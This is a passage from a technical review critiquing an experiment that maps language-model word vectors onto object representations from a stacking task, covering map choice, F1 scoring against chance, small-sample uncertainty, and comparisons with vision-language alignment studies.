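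Collell and Moens (2018), in *Do Neural Network Cross-Modal Mappings Really Bridge Modalities?*, observed the same tendency with real pictures. They mapped static GloVe word vectors to vectors averaged over photographs of the things the words name. For each test word, they compared the mapped vector's ten nearest neighbours with the word's neighbours among the original text vectors and among the picture vectors. With a linear map, 38% of the neighbours matched those in the text space and 24% matched those in the picture space. A small neural network did slightly better, at 35% and 27%.

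A linear map with random weights barely changed the correlation between GloVe vectors and the human similarity ratings in WordSim-353, which was 0.632 before the map and 0.630 after it. Mapped words can therefore form sensible groups even when the map hasn't been fitted to anything. If "flat" and "round" form separate clusters in the object space, the language model may already have separated them. It is more informative to see which objects each cluster is close to.

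Ridge regression also tends to create "hubs", objects that are the nearest neighbours of many unrelated words. Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, proved that mapped training vectors never spread more widely along their main direction than the targets do, even with no penalty. Held-out words therefore tend to fall closer to the centre than the objects they should match, and objects near the centre become hubs. The stacking vectors all have length 1, so they are equally far from the origin, but they can still differ in their distance from the average object, towards which the map pulls the words. Shigeto and colleagues recommend mapping in the opposite direction, from targets to sources, which improved their results in translation and image labelling.

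### When the sentence names the object

A small example shows how sentence context can produce a correct answer. Suppose the word vectors have two dimensions, with "cube" at (1, 0) and "sphere" at (−1, 0), and the object space has one, with cubes at +1 and spheres at −1. Both averages are zero, so centring changes nothing. With almost no penalty, the fitted map returns the first coordinate of a word's vector and ignores the second.

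If the held-out word "flat" is at (0, 1), its vector is at right angles to those for "cube" and "sphere", so the language model represents it as unrelated to either. It maps to 0, halfway between the objects. If the vector instead comes from a sentence about cubes, and attention has added 30% of the vector for "cube", then "flat" is at (0.3, 1) and maps to 0.3. This is closer to the cubes than to the spheres, so the test counts "flat" as correctly identified.

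With a penalty of 1, XXᵀ + λI has 3 in its top-left corner instead of 2, and every mapped value shrinks to two thirds of what it was:

| Word | Vector | Mapped value, almost no penalty | Mapped value, penalty of 1 | Nearest object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cube" | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.67 | cube |
| "sphere" | (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.67 | sphere |
| "flat", no context | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | neither |
| "flat" with 30% of "cube" | (0.3, 1) | 0.3 | 0.2 | cube |
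| "round" with 30% of "sphere" | (−0.3, 1) | −0.3 | −0.2 | sphere |

The dual form gives the same answer. With a penalty of 1, the weights for "flat" are 0.1 on the cube and −0.1 on the sphere, and 0.1 × 1 + (−0.1) × (−1) = 0.2. The penalty changes the word's mapped position but not which object is nearest. Adding 1% of "cube" would give the same nearest object as adding 30%, since only the sign of the result matters.

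In the last row's example, "flat" and "round" have the same vector without context, so the language model has no information that distinguishes them. The test still gets both right because one word came from sentences about cubes and the other from sentences about spheres.

Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, give good evidence that vectors take in this sort of information. They generated five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and trained classifiers to recover facts about one word from the vector of another. They chose the sentences so that classifiers using static GloVe vectors of the other words performed at chance. With vectors from BERT's final layer, the classifiers identified with high accuracy whether the subject was singular or plural from any word in the sentence, and they did well on whether it was animate. They identified the subject's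 gender from other words about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These classifiers were small neural networks, which may detect information that a linear map would miss. Klafka and Ettinger also found that vectors retain general features of neighbouring words more reliably than the words' identities. A general feature is enough for the stacking test, because the vector for "flat" only needs to carry something that the names of flat-sided objects share, not the exact word "cube" from its sentence.

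Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy report no control for how the object names in their sentences affect the other words' vectors. The design suggests that this effect accounts for part of their results, but its size is unknown. Real vectors for "flat" may well resemble those for "cube" even when the sentence doesn't name a cube. The map cannot separate this resemblance from the sentence's effect because it receives only their sum. Vectors from sentences that never name an object would show how much of the resemblance remains.

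The pairing rule raises a further concern about the hint and the reverse test, in which the researchers fitted the map on words for properties and actions. They matched each vector with an object named in the same sentence. For example, they paired "flat" with a cube in a sentence about cubes and with a pyramid in a sentence about pyramids. The word is the same in both, so any consistent difference between the two vectors must come from the rest of the sentence. To fit such pairs, the map has to use traces of the object's name in the vectors. Those traces should be much stronger in the vector for "cube" itself, which would make that word easy to map correctly. This too is inferred from the procedure, not measured.

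### Rotations and nonlinear maps

Orthogonal Procrustes, the main alternative to ridge regression, allows only rotations and reflections. It finds the matrix R that minimises ‖RX − Y‖² subject to RᵀR = I, which preserves all distances and angles between words. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, give the standard solution, which Schönemann published in 1966. A singular value decomposition writes YXᵀ as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices and Σ contains the amounts of stretching. The best R is UVᵀ, which omits the stretching.

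Ridge regression can fit even shuffled pairs given enough dimensions, but Procrustes can match the training pairs exactly only if the words are already the same distances apart as their objects. A good Procrustes fit to the training pairs is therefore some evidence of a shared arrangement. Maystre and his co-authors proved a related bound for inexact matches. If the dot products in two spaces of D dimensions differ by δ on average (as a root mean square), the best rotation leaves an average squared distance of at most √(2D)·δ between mapped vectors and targets. In 64 dimensions, a difference of 0.02 gives a bound of 0.23, while the squared distance between two unrelated vectors of length 1 is typically about 2. A difference of 0.2 gives a bound of about 2.3, which is too loose to be useful.

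However, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out that Procrustes needs spaces with equal numbers of dimensions, and either known pairs or a way to find them. Rubab and colleagues add zeros to the shorter vectors. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) instead reduce the larger space with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions where the data vary most. Either method could give 768-dimensional word vectors and 64-dimensional object vectors the same number of dimensions, but the researcher would also have to put them on a common scale.

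Comparing the two kinds of map can help separate readout from shared structure. When Rubab and her co-authors mapped face vectors from the image model Florence-2 to another, Kosmos-2, a rotation found the right person 54% of the time and an unrestricted linear map 92%. The information was present in linear form, but the distances between faces did not match well. If the stacking words succeeded under ridge regression but failed under Procrustes, that would support the readout claim and give much weaker support to shared structure. Procrustes does not help with sentence context. In the example above, the two words are already as far apart as the two objects, and a rotation still puts "flat" with 30% of "cube" nearer the cube.

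Rotations also need less data. In Rubab and colleagues' experiments, Procrustes and ridge regression both found the right person more than 70% of the time with a tenth of the training data. The unpenalised linear map overfitted and overtook them only with more data. This is a good reason to avoid plain least squares in an experiment with fifty pairs.

Researchers could also allow nonlinear maps, but a sufficiently flexible one could place "flat" among any objects they chose, so a success with it would show less about the language model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) demonstrate a similar problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, which studies maps that link a neural network's internal vectors to the steps of an algorithm. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. In experiments, they reached a perfect score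 on their measure of agreement with language models whose weights were random.

But a linear map may miss information that is present. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks hold some concepts in a nonlinear form, so a failed linear test doesn't prove that the information is absent. In the closest comparisons, linear maps seem to miss little. More flexible maps added little to Rubab and colleagues' results, and the neural networks in Collell and Moens's study beat linear maps by only three percentage points in neighbours shared with the pictures.

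### The face-recognition precedent

Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy took their method partly from research on face recognition. In *Canonical Face Embeddings* (2021), McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues compared ten networks that differed in design, training photographs or loss function. Each network turns a photograph into a vector, and two photographs count as showing the same person if their vectors are close enough. The researchers passed 11,856 photographs through both networks of a pair, fitted a linear map from one set of vectors to the other, and tested the map on different photographs.

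They measured the true accept rate, the share of genuine matches a system accepts when it also accepts 1% of false ones. Networks averaged 0.96 when comparing their own vectors. When one of the two vectors was mapped from a different network, the average was 0.95 with a linear map and 0.91 with a rotation. So even a rotation preserved most of the information the networks used to tell people apart. The researchers concluded that the task largely determines how the vectors are arranged, whatever the network's design.

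This is strong evidence that linear maps can find a shared arrangement where one exists, but it gives much less reason to expect one between words and stacked objects. All ten face networks had learned to distinguish people using photographs of their faces, whereas BERT learned to predict missing words and the object network learned to separate types of object by how they moved. If the face networks match because they learned the same task, that reason doesn't apply to BERT and the object network.

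The training pairs also differed. In the face experiment, both vectors in a pair came from the same photograph, whereas a sentence about cubes and an attempt at stacking one share only the type of object. A linear map may still work with such loosely matched pairs. In *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020) fitted maps between four face networks using pairs of different photographs of the same person, and lost at most one percentage point of accuracy. But they had 2,700 pairs for 512 dimensions, or about five pairs per dimension, and the 2021 study had about 23 per dimension for most of its networks. The stacking experiment has only one pair for every 15 dimensions of BERT and one for every 41 of XLM. When the 2021 study reduced its data to 256 pairs, it fitted only rotations, and many of the maps still worked well, but some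 became much worse.

High accuracy after mapping doesn't guarantee that two spaces are alike. The 2020 study proved that, for networks ending in a linear classifier, one can usually construct a linear map that lets the second network's classifier reproduce the first network's answers exactly, even if the second network's own vectors are random noise. To guard against this, the study fitted its maps to the vectors without using the classifiers and included an untrained network for comparison. The untrained network's vectors reached at most about 5% accuracy after mapping, while maps between trained image classifiers typically lost about 2% of the original accuracy.

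Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy likewise fitted their map to vectors rather than to a score, but they did not try an untrained language model. They give one other reason to expect a match: different vectors for the same object lie together in one region, much as Ethayarajh found for contextual vectors of the same word. However, two spaces can both contain clusters and still arrange them differently, so held-out words are needed to test whether the arrangements agree.

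## Scoring whether held-out words land in the right place

After fitting the map, Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy applied it to held-out word vectors and scored the results in two ways. One score measures whether a word lands near the right objects. The other measures whether contrasting words, such as "flat" and "round", land apart. The two scores can give different results, and the paper's claim that nouns help with verbs more than verbs help with nouns depends on which score one uses.

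### Nearest neighbours and cluster centres

For the first score, the researchers found the five object vectors closest to each mapped word vector and used them to classify it. A vector for "flat" is correct if most of its five neighbours are flat-sided objects. They report the results as macro-averaged F1, which Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, writes as

macro F1 = (2/n) Σᵢ correctᵢ / (assignedᵢ + actualᵢ)

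Here n is the number of classes, correctᵢ is the number of vectors the classifier correctly puts in class i, assignedᵢ is the total number it puts there, and actualᵢ is the number that belong there. Suppose there are ten vectors for "flat" and ten for "round", and the classifier gets nine of the flat vectors and six of the round ones right. It has assigned 13 vectors to the flat class and seven to the round one. The F1 scores are 18/23 = 0.78 and 12/17 = 0.71, and their average is 0.74.

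For the second score, the researchers averaged each word's mapped vectors to find the centre of its cluster, then measured the cosine similarity between the two centres. This score doesn't depend on where the objects are. Suppose the flat objects lie at (1, 0) and the round ones at (−1, 0), and the map sends "flat" to (−0.6, 0.8) and "round" to (−0.6, −0.8). The words are well separated, with a similarity of −0.28, but both are closer to the round objects, so the classifier gets every "flat" wrong. If the map instead sends "flat" to (0.1, 1) and "round" to (−0.1, 1), their similarity is 0.98, so the centres almost coincide. But each word is closer to its own objects, so the classifier gets both right.

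Both kinds of disagreement occur in the experiment. When Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy fitted the map on object names alone, RoBERTa's vectors for "flat" and "round" formed two clearly separate clusters, but "flat" lay closer to the round objects and "round" lay away from all the objects. The F1 score was 0.34. ALBERT showed the opposite pattern in the reverse test. As the researchers added property and action words to the fit, its clusters for contrasting object names at first moved closer together, but it still scored between 0.78 and 0.88 on the four main pairs of object names.

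BERT's "flat" and "round" also formed separate clusters. The researchers saw no clear match between those clusters and the flat and round objects, but the F1 score was 0.89. The classifier depends only on which objects are closest, not on how far away they are, so a high score does not mean the words landed among the objects.

### The results with and without hints

The first table gives the F1 scores for maps fitted on object names. In each cell, the first number is the score before the hint and the second is the score after it. The number of test vectors is in brackets.

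| Model | flat/round (103) | stack/roll (56) | stable/unstable (22) | stand/fall (10) | block/ball (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.16 → 0.78 | 0.28 (printed as 0.58) → 0.91 | 0.60 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.93 |
| RoBERTa | 0.34 → 0.90 | 0.16 → 0.89 | 0.29 → 1.00 | 0.37 → 1.00 | 0.67 → 0.90 |
| ALBERT | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.65 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 1.00 | 0.60 → 0.66 |
| XLM | 0.73 → 0.98 | 0.53 → 1.00 | 0.37 → 0.73 | 0.29 → 1.00 | 0.79 → 0.97 |

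The second table covers the reverse test, with 30 vectors in each column. The cylinder and cone columns compare the same object resting on its flat side and on its round edge.

| Model | cube/sphere | pyramid/capsule | cylinder, flat/round | cone, flat/round | block/ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 → 0.97 | 0.46 → 1.00 | 0.34 → 0.78 | 0.40 → 0.84 | 0.83 → 0.93 |
| RoBERTa | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.44 → 0.94 | 0.40 → 0.78 | 0.49 → 0.87 | 0.55 → 0.90 |
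| ALBERT | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.78 → 0.88 | 0.46 → 0.66 |
| XLM | 0.40 → 1.00 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.49 → 0.81 | 0.36 → 0.91 | 0.55 → 0.97 |

BERT's printed F1 score of 0.58 for stable/unstable before the hint is almost certainly a misprint. Adding the printed gain of 0.63 would give 1.21, and F1 cannot exceed 1. Subtracting the gain from the final score of 0.91 gives 0.28. The other 39 printed gains are all consistent with their scores, and 0.58 is also ALBERT's score in the same column, so someone may have copied the wrong number. Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy also write that ALBERT did best on eight of the ten pairs before hints, which is true only if BERT did not tie with it on this one.

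They suggest that ALBERT, the smallest of the four models, did well because its vectors for object names and related words already overlap. This explanation is consistent with the algebra of the map, but the overlap could come from what the words mean or from related words appearing in the same sentences as object names.

They also explain why stable/unstable was hard. Few of the sentences used these words, and a sphere is unstable only when somebody tries to stack it. However, stack/roll was just as hard, averaging 0.38 across the four models before hints, the same as stable/unstable with the corrected score. Spheres roll without being stacked, so this explanation must be incomplete.

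### What guessing would score

To interpret these numbers, we need to know how many classes the classifier chose between, but Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy don't say. There were probably two, because the words come in opposed pairs and a plot of all the mapped words marks each one as clustering with either flat-sided or round objects. If each type of object had its own class, "flat" would have no single right answer.

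With two classes of equal size, guessing at random gives each class an F1 of about 2 × 0.25/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so the average is also 0.5. Choosing the same class every time gives an F1 of 2 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 for the chosen class and 0 for the other, so the average is 0.33.

BERT and RoBERTa both scored 0.16 on stack/roll, well below either figure. With equal classes, only about nine of the 56 vectors would be right. If the vectors were independent, random guessing would do that badly about once in eight million tries. The natural explanation would be that the map had swapped the two words, sending "stack" to the round objects and "roll" to the flat ones. In that case the vectors would contain the distinction, and the map's only error would be to reverse it.

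But the classes may have differed in size, since the researchers chose macro-averaging so that good results on common classes would not hide bad results on rare ones. By Opitz's formula, if there are two classes and every vector is assigned to the same one, the score is p/(1 + p), where p is that class's share of the vectors. If 11 of the 56 vectors belonged to one class and the map sent all 56 to that class's region, the score would be 11/67, or 0.16. Sending every vector to one region would also explain why two different models have exactly the same score.

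Several other scores fit the same pattern:

| Pair | Vectors | Split that would fit | Score for always giving one answer | Matching scores before hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat/round | 103 | 50 and 53 | 0.33 or 0.34 | RoBERTa 0.34 |
| stack/roll | 56 | 11 and 45 | 0.16 or 0.45 | BERT 0.16, RoBERTa 0.16 |
| stable/unstable | 22 | 9 and 13 | 0.29 or 0.37 | RoBERTa 0.29, XLM 0.37 |
| stand/fall | 10 | 4 and 6 | 0.29 or 0.375 | XLM 0.29, RoBERTa 0.37 |
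| block/ball | 30 | 15 and 15 | 0.33 | BERT 0.33 |

The paper gives neither the class sizes nor the individual answers, so this is a reconstruction. Other patterns of error could produce the same numbers, and some split will often fit a single score by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the two rows where class sizes inferred from different models' scores add up to the right total (9 + 13 = 22 and 4 + 6 = 10). Equal classes are also plausible for block/ball because the researchers generated 20 sentences for each word, and setting aside five of each for the hint would leave 15.

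On this reading, RoBERTa's map put almost everything in one region for four of the five pairs, which agrees with the finding that its "flat" lay nearer the round objects. Such a constant answer means that the map failed to identify the words, and that the 0.16 is poor evidence of a swap. The vectors may still have contained the distinction, since two clusters can lie apart within one region.

Macro-averaged recall would have settled the question. It is calculated by finding the share of each class's vectors that the classifier gets right, then averaging those shares across classes. Opitz shows that chance classifiers score 1/n on it, where n is the number of classes, whatever the class sizes. With two classes, a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 0.5, and one that completely swapped the classes would score 0.

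### Small numbers of sentences and words

After the hint, all four models scored 1.00 on stand/fall, which means ten correct vectors out of ten. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/N), gives zero when p is 1, even though ten vectors can't remove all uncertainty. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this formula when samples are large, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using it for small tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. In their simulations, the formula usually gave error bars that were too narrow.

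If the true success rate is θ, the probability of ten successes out of ten is θ¹⁰. Setting this to 0.025, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval, gives the exact interval's lower limit, θ = 0.69. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues prefer because the exact one tends to be too wide, has a lower limit of 0.72. A perfect score on this pair is therefore compatible with a map that gets more than a quarter of such vectors wrong. It would take about 35 correct answers in a row to raise the exact limit to 0.90.

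Small tests also make gains look larger than they are. ALBERT's score on stand/fall rose from 0.89 to 1.00 with the hint, the same increase that one more correct vector would produce.

These calculations treat each vector as an independent trial, but the ten vectors represent only two words, in sentences that one chatbot wrote about one activity. Bowyer and colleagues discuss a similar problem in reading tests with several questions about each passage. If a passage is easy for a model, the model will tend to answer all its questions correctly, so ten questions about two passages provide less information than ten questions about ten passages. In their simulations, even a standard correction for such grouping gave unreliable error bars when there was little data.

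In the worst case, all the vectors of a word land together. The test then has only two independent results, one for "stand" and one for "fall", and a map that sent each word to a random side would get both right one time in four. To show that a map works for property words in general, researchers need to test more words. Adding more sentences that contain "stand" and "fall" won't help much.

Some of the scores before hints are still clearly better than guessing, at least for the words tested. With 30 independent vectors in two equal classes, random guessing gets 21 or more right only about 2% of the time, so scores above roughly 0.70 are hard to attribute to luck. In the reverse test, seven of the 20 scores are above that level, four of them ALBERT's. In the first table, the clearest successes are flat/round for BERT, ALBERT and XLM. These results support the readout claim for those words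 and models, but RoBERTa failed on flat/round, so the claim doesn't extend to every transformer.

### What a hint changes

After adding a hint, Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy tested other occurrences of the same word. The hint had already given the fitted map information about where "flat" belongs, and other vectors for "flat" tend to resemble the five in the hint, so the test mainly measures whether vectors of the same word are alike. Because the map can fit almost any pairing, new vectors for "flat" would probably have landed among the spheres if the hint had paired the word with spheres. The researchers did not report this control, which would have shown how much of the hinted score depends on the language model and how much on the answer in the hint.

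Li and colleagues avoided the problem when they mapped vectors between image models and language models. They fitted the map on 70% of the concepts and tested it on the other 30%, so none of the tested concepts had influenced the fit.

The hinted scores show only whether five labelled examples are enough to place later uses of a word, and usually they are. Only three of the 40 hinted scores are below 0.78: ALBERT's 0.66 on block/ball, which appears in both tables and so counts twice, and XLM's 0.73 on stable/unstable. This could be useful for teaching a simulated agent new words, but it doesn't show that the words were already in the right place in the language model.

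Averaged over all ten columns, RoBERTa gained 0.45 from hints, XLM 0.44, BERT 0.40 and ALBERT 0.10. ALBERT gained least because it started highest and had the least room to improve. Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy write that XLM typically gained most, and suggest that larger models may represent more senses of a word, which makes it harder to connect the physical sense to objects without help. But XLM's vectors also have almost three times as many dimensions as the others', which gives the map more directions in which to fit the five new pairs. The experiment cannot show that size or multiple word senses caused the difference, because the four models differ in several ways at once.

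### Do nouns help verbs more than verbs help nouns?

Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy conclude that fitting the map on object names usually helps it place verbs and attributes more than the reverse. They connect this with the psychologist Dedre Gentner's 2006 argument that children can learn the names of concrete objects very early, while verbs and attributes are harder. Languages differ in how they divide an event among their verbs, whereas an object is physically present and stays in one piece. On this view, children use the objects they know to learn words for what objects do. Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy say they do not think people use an affine map.

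The F1 scores do not support their conclusion. The next table averages the pre-hint scores over the first four columns of each results table, leaving out block/ball because it appears in both.

| Model | Fitted on object names, tested on properties and actions | Fitted on properties and actions, tested on object names |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| RoBERTa | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| ALBERT | 0.76 | 0.84 |
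| XLM | 0.48 | 0.43 |

The reverse direction is higher for three of the four models, although BERT's difference is too small to matter. With the misprinted 0.58, BERT's first average would be 0.56, and each direction would be higher for two models. Only XLM's averages support the paper's conclusion with either number.

These averages do not establish the opposite conclusion either, because the two tables differ in both the words used for fitting and the words tested. Object names might score higher because property words are good training material, or because object names are easier to place. The second explanation would agree with part of Gentner's view, that nouns are easier than verbs, but it would not show whether nouns help with verbs. The pairing rule may also have made the reverse test easier by training the map to use traces of the object names.

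The fairest comparison is block/ball, since the tested words are the same in both tables. Fitting on object names gave better results for RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLM, but much worse ones for BERT. The average is 0.60 in both directions. One would expect fitting on object names to have an advantage here, since the training words include the synonyms "cube" and "sphere".

The conclusion therefore rests on the separation of cluster centres. As the researchers added object names to the fit, "flat" and "round" moved apart, as did other contrasting words, especially in ALBERT. In XLM, a map fitted only on cubes, spheres and eggs barely separated "flat" from "round", while a map fitted on all the objects separated them clearly and put most of their vectors with the right objects. When the researchers started with property and action words instead, the object names in BERT and XLM did not separate much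 before the hint, but some of those in RoBERTa did.

This is a real difference between the two procedures, but separation doesn't show that the words landed in the right place. It may also grow because adding more names to the fit brings more directions of the word space into use, which may move almost any two words apart. Measuring the distance between two words unrelated to stacking as more names enter the fit would show how much of this growth happens for words in general.

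The comparison with children is loose. Gentner's claim is about what people find easy to learn over time, but all four language models had already learned nouns and verbs before the experiment began. The order of fitting affected the map but not the models.

### How the number of candidates changes a score

XLM's score of 0.53 on stack/roll is close to chance. Mikolov and his co-authors' score of 53% for translating English words into Spanish was impressive, because their map had to pick the correct word out of a large vocabulary. The two measures aren't identical, but the scores mean different things mostly because the tests have different numbers of possible answers.

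Studies with many candidates often report precision at k, the share of test items whose correct match is among the k nearest candidates. If the mapped vector for "lemon" has "lime" as its nearest candidate and "lemon" as its second nearest, the item counts as wrong at k = 1 and correct at k = 2. With n candidates and one correct match, random ranking scores k/n on average.

Another measure, pairwise matching, compares the correct candidate with a wrong one and counts how often the correct candidate fits better. Chance is 0.5 however many candidates there are. Suppose that a map puts the correct candidate closer than a randomly chosen wrong one 99% of the time, with each comparison independent. Its pairwise score is always 0.99, but its precision depends on how many wrong candidates there are:

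| Candidates | Pairwise matching | Precision at 1 | Chance at 1 | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.5 | – |
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | nearly 1 |
| 101 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.01 | nearly 1 |
| 1,001 | 0.99 | below 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.46 |

With 1,001 candidates, about ten wrong ones will typically be closer than the right one. The map is the same in every row. Li and colleagues, who used 79,059 candidate names, point out that pairwise matching can be almost perfect in a set that large while precision at 100 is zero.

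If the stacking classifier had two classes, its scores are the same kind as those in the first row, so a score of 0.9 is not directly comparable to a precision figure from a large vocabulary.

A third measure, mutual nearest neighbours, compares two spaces that represent the same n items, for example as pictures in one and captions in the other. For each item, researchers find its k nearest neighbours in each space and calculate the share that appear in both, then average over all items. The score expected by chance is about k/n. This measure requires no fitted map, so a flexible map can't create the agreement.

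The score here also depends on the number of candidates. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared an image model with a language model using k = 10. The score was 0.135 with 1,024 items to choose neighbours from and 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a photographed car may be the few other cars, so both models agree. In a large one, the image model's nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Agreement between two language models, or two image models, stayed at 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the drop isn't just a product of the measure.

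When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the items, the score for images and text stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives a more optimistic picture of local structure, since it found that agreement between neighbours remained strong after a correction for chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that the neighbourhoods in that study also covered about 1% of the items, and that neighbourhoods this broad capture categories and little else.

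For example, the measure could show whether "egg" is the nearest neighbour of "sphere" in both spaces for the nine object types in the stacking experiment. A randomly chosen neighbour would match one time in eight. With so few items, the measure could detect only broad agreement, but it would avoid fitting tens of thousands of weights to about 50 pairs.

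## Repeating the test with vision and audio models

The stacking experiment had nine kinds of object, about fifty training pairs and probably only two possible answers. Networks trained on photographs or sound recordings provide much larger object spaces, so researchers can hold out hundreds of words and test the map against thousands of possible answers.

### From photographs to words

Li and colleagues ran the test with a large vocabulary and in the opposite direction, from images to words. They took image vectors from fourteen vision models in three families. The ResNet models were trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and the SegFormer models were trained to do the same and then to mark out the objects in a scene. The MAE models were trained to fill in hidden patches of photographs, without labels. The fourteen language models were six sizes of BERT, three of GPT-2, three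 of OPT and two of LLaMA-2.

The concepts came from ImageNet-21K, a collection of photographs that people have sorted by noun. Li and colleagues excluded the 1,000 categories that the vision models had trained on, which left 5,942 concepts with 7,194 names. For each concept, they averaged the vectors of its more than 100 photographs, and for each name, they averaged the language model's vectors over Wikipedia sentences. They then fitted a rotation on 70% of the concepts and tested it on the rest, repeating this for five random splits. Most of the 79,059 candidate names came from an English word list and had no photographs.

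The best pair was ResNet152 with OPT-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters. The table compares its scores with three baselines.

| | Right word nearest | Among the 10 nearest | Among the 100 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 to OPT-30B | about 5% | about 33% | 64.1% |
| Word length and frequency only | 0.003% | 0.013% | 0.61% |
| Shuffled word vectors | 0.000% | 0.012% | 0.11% |
| Random choice | 0.0015% | 0.015% | 0.15% |

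(Elsewhere the paper puts the best scores at one in five for k = 10 and more than two thirds for k = 100.)

The random baseline rules out luck. For the length and frequency baseline, Li and colleagues replaced each word vector with two numbers, the word's length and how often it occurs in Wikipedia. These could help a map if common words name commonly photographed things, or long words name complicated ones. The map found the right word among 100 four times as often as guessing, so the two numbers carry a little information, but far too little to explain the result. For the remaining baseline, they shuffled OPT's word vectors and fitted a rotation from the shuffled copy to the original. The rotation did no better than guessing, so a rotation cannot connect two sets of vectors whose arrangements are unrelated.

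None of the three baselines uses static word vectors, so the comparison does not rule out word association as an explanation. It is still evidence for some shared structure between image and word vectors, because a rotation preserves distances and the tested concepts were not used to fit it.

Li and colleagues estimate that a word's ten nearest neighbours are roughly its grammatical forms and synonyms, and its hundred nearest a broad class of things. The scores show that the map does more than find the broad class. If the 100 words nearest each photograph were in random order, the right word would be nearest only 0.6% of the time and among the ten nearest 6% of the time.

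Their examples include near misses. With the largest MAE model, photographs of carabiners land nearest to "clamp", "wrench", "screwdriver" and "socket wrench", and "carabiner" comes fifth. For the royal palm, the nearest words are "palmyra", "palmyra palm", "palm", "palais" and "palatines". "Royal palm" comes sixth, with "palazzo" and "paladins" further down. Palaces and paladins don't look like palm trees, so part of this list reflects spelling.

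ResNet did best overall, perhaps because learning to classify photographs had already pushed its vectors towards nameable categories. The MAE models are a better test because they trained without labels, and the largest still scored about 55% at k = 100 with OPT-30B. However, people had sorted the photographs by noun before their vectors were averaged, so even the averaged MAE vectors reflected human categories.

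### Which words the map finds

Li and colleagues also ran a test much like the stacking experiment. They fitted the map on 1,337 nouns and tested it on 157 adjectives and 196 verbs, using a different collection of photographs. The candidates were only these 1,690 words, so guessing scores about 6% at k = 100 and 0.6% at k = 10. With ResNet152 and OPT-30B, the right adjective was among the 100 nearest words 57% of the time and among the ten nearest 23% of the time. For verbs, the figures were 61% and 14%. These scores are well above chance, so a map fitted on nouns carries over to adjectives and verbs. But the nearest word was rarely the right one. Even the best vision model on this measure, a SegFormer, matched only five of the 157 adjectives and two of the 196 verbs.

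When the training and test sets both mixed all three kinds of word, the score at k = 100 rose to 82%. About four fifths of the test words would have been nouns, so the higher score is not good evidence that training on verbs helps with verbs. Li and colleagues did not fit a map on verbs and test it on nouns, so their results don't show whether training on nouns helps with verbs more than training on verbs helps with nouns.

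Words with several meanings were harder to find. For ResNet152 and OPT-30B, the score at k = 100 was 57% for names with one meaning, 40% for those with two or three, and 25% for those with four or more. An average over Wikipedia sentences mixes the meanings, which probably explains the drop. Scores were also lower for frequent words, at 25% for names among the 10,000 most frequent and 64% for those outside the top 100,000. Frequent words tend to have more meanings, so this may be largely the same effect, but Li and colleagues did not separate frequency from number of meanings.

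Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. When they compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn whole passages into vectors, the pairs agreed more about frequent words. The researchers attribute this to training data, since a model trained on more examples of a word can place it more precisely. The two findings are compatible because two text models can blend the meanings of "bank" in the same way and still agree, whereas a set of photographs usually shows only one meaning.

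By these results, "roll", "stand", "fall" and "block" should be among the hardest words to map, because they are common and have many meanings. Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy avoided some of this difficulty by using sentences that were all about stacking.

Scores also depended on how similar a concept's photographs were to one another. With ResNet152 and OPT-30B, concepts with similar photographs scored 70%, and those with the most varied photographs scored 58%. Maps trained on 297 pairs, 5% of the collection, still scored well above a baseline of just under 2%. But 297 pairs is about six times as many as in the stacking experiment, and each pair was for a different concept.

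Averaging probably raised all these scores. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) fitted ridge regressions between vision and language models and averaged the vectors of several captions for the same picture. The predictions improved with each caption up to about ten, and averaging several pictures for the same caption helped up to about seven. Averaging did not help when the researchers shuffled the pairs, so it does not raise scores automatically. Li and colleagues' figures therefore describe how well a typical lemon matches the typical use of "lemon". The stacking experiment paired single attempts with single occurrences of a word, which is a noisier test.

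### Sounds the probe had not heard

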